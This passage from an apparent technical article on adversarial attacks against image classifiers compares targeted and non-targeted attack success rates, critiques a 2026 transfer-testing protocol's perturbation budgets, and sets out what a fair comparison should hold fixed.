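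The very large gap in the second row is also due more to one loss function than to the use of targets. Non-targeted FAB lowered that network's accuracy to 38.88%, almost ten points below non-targeted Auto-PGD, so a better non-targeted attack could find most of the same errors.

### A transfer test with two budgets

Transfer studies often allow an L∞ change of up to 16/255 and count any error as a success. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that a change this large can cause errors simply by damaging the image. Such errors would not show that two models share a weakness.

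The protocol they proposed in July 2026 therefore uses 4/255 for its main non-targeted test. It allows 16/255 for targeted attacks, because general damage is unlikely to produce one particular label. They also tried targeted attacks at 4/255 but consider that test too strict, since almost no attack succeeds. Every test uses only images, usually 500, that all the compared systems classify correctly before the attack, so that ordinary mistakes don't count as successful attacks.

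The table gives success rates for examples built on an undefended ResNet-50, averaged over three other undefended networks:

| Attack | Non-targeted, 16/255 | Non-targeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 0.3% |

In the protocol's two recommended tests, OPS has similar success rates, with 14.3% for the non-targeted attack at 4/255 and 11.7% for the targeted attack at 16/255. At equal budgets, the non-targeted attack succeeds far more often, with 71.9% against 11.7% at 16/255 and 14.3% against 0.3% at 4/255. The protocol may be a reasonable way to look for shared weaknesses, but its two main figures can't show how much harder the targeted goal is, because they come from different budgets.

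The evidence is mixed on whether damage explains the high non-targeted rates. Plain PGD examples built on ResNet-50 fooled the other networks only 6.2% of the time at 16/255, so a perturbation of that size doesn't cause many errors by itself. PGD examples built on a defended Swin-B network fooled undefended networks 78.5% of the time at the same budget. Wang, Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the usual test overestimates transfer, but a robust surrogate may also produce perturbations that other networks respond to in the same way. Testing random noise of the same size would measure the damage directly.

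The targeted rates are probably too low as well. The listed settings use 10 iterations for both targeted and non-targeted attacks, whereas the February 2026 transfer benchmark uses 300 for targeted attacks. BFA usually missed the target even on its own surrogate, as it did in that benchmark.

### What a fair comparison should hold fixed

A fair comparison of targeted and non-targeted attacks should use the same network, images, norm and range of budgets for both. The network should classify every image correctly before either attack, and the researcher should state the rule for choosing targets.

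Giving both attacks the same number of iterations is fair if the attacker has a fixed amount of time, but it favours the non-targeted attack, which usually levels off sooner. Comparing the success rates they can eventually reach requires running both until more steps no longer help. A plot of success rate against total gradient computations shows both comparisons, provided the total includes every random start and every target. Each attack also needs a loss suited to its goal, and both need equally careful tuning.

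Researchers should also check every targeted example for any error, not just for the target label. Suppose a non-targeted attack causes a network to misclassify 600 of 1,000 images, and targeted attacks cause errors on 150 of the remaining 400. The network's non-targeted error rate is then at least 75%, not 60%. With the results combined, the reported non-targeted rate is never below the targeted one, but the extra runs must count towards the non-targeted attack's computing time.
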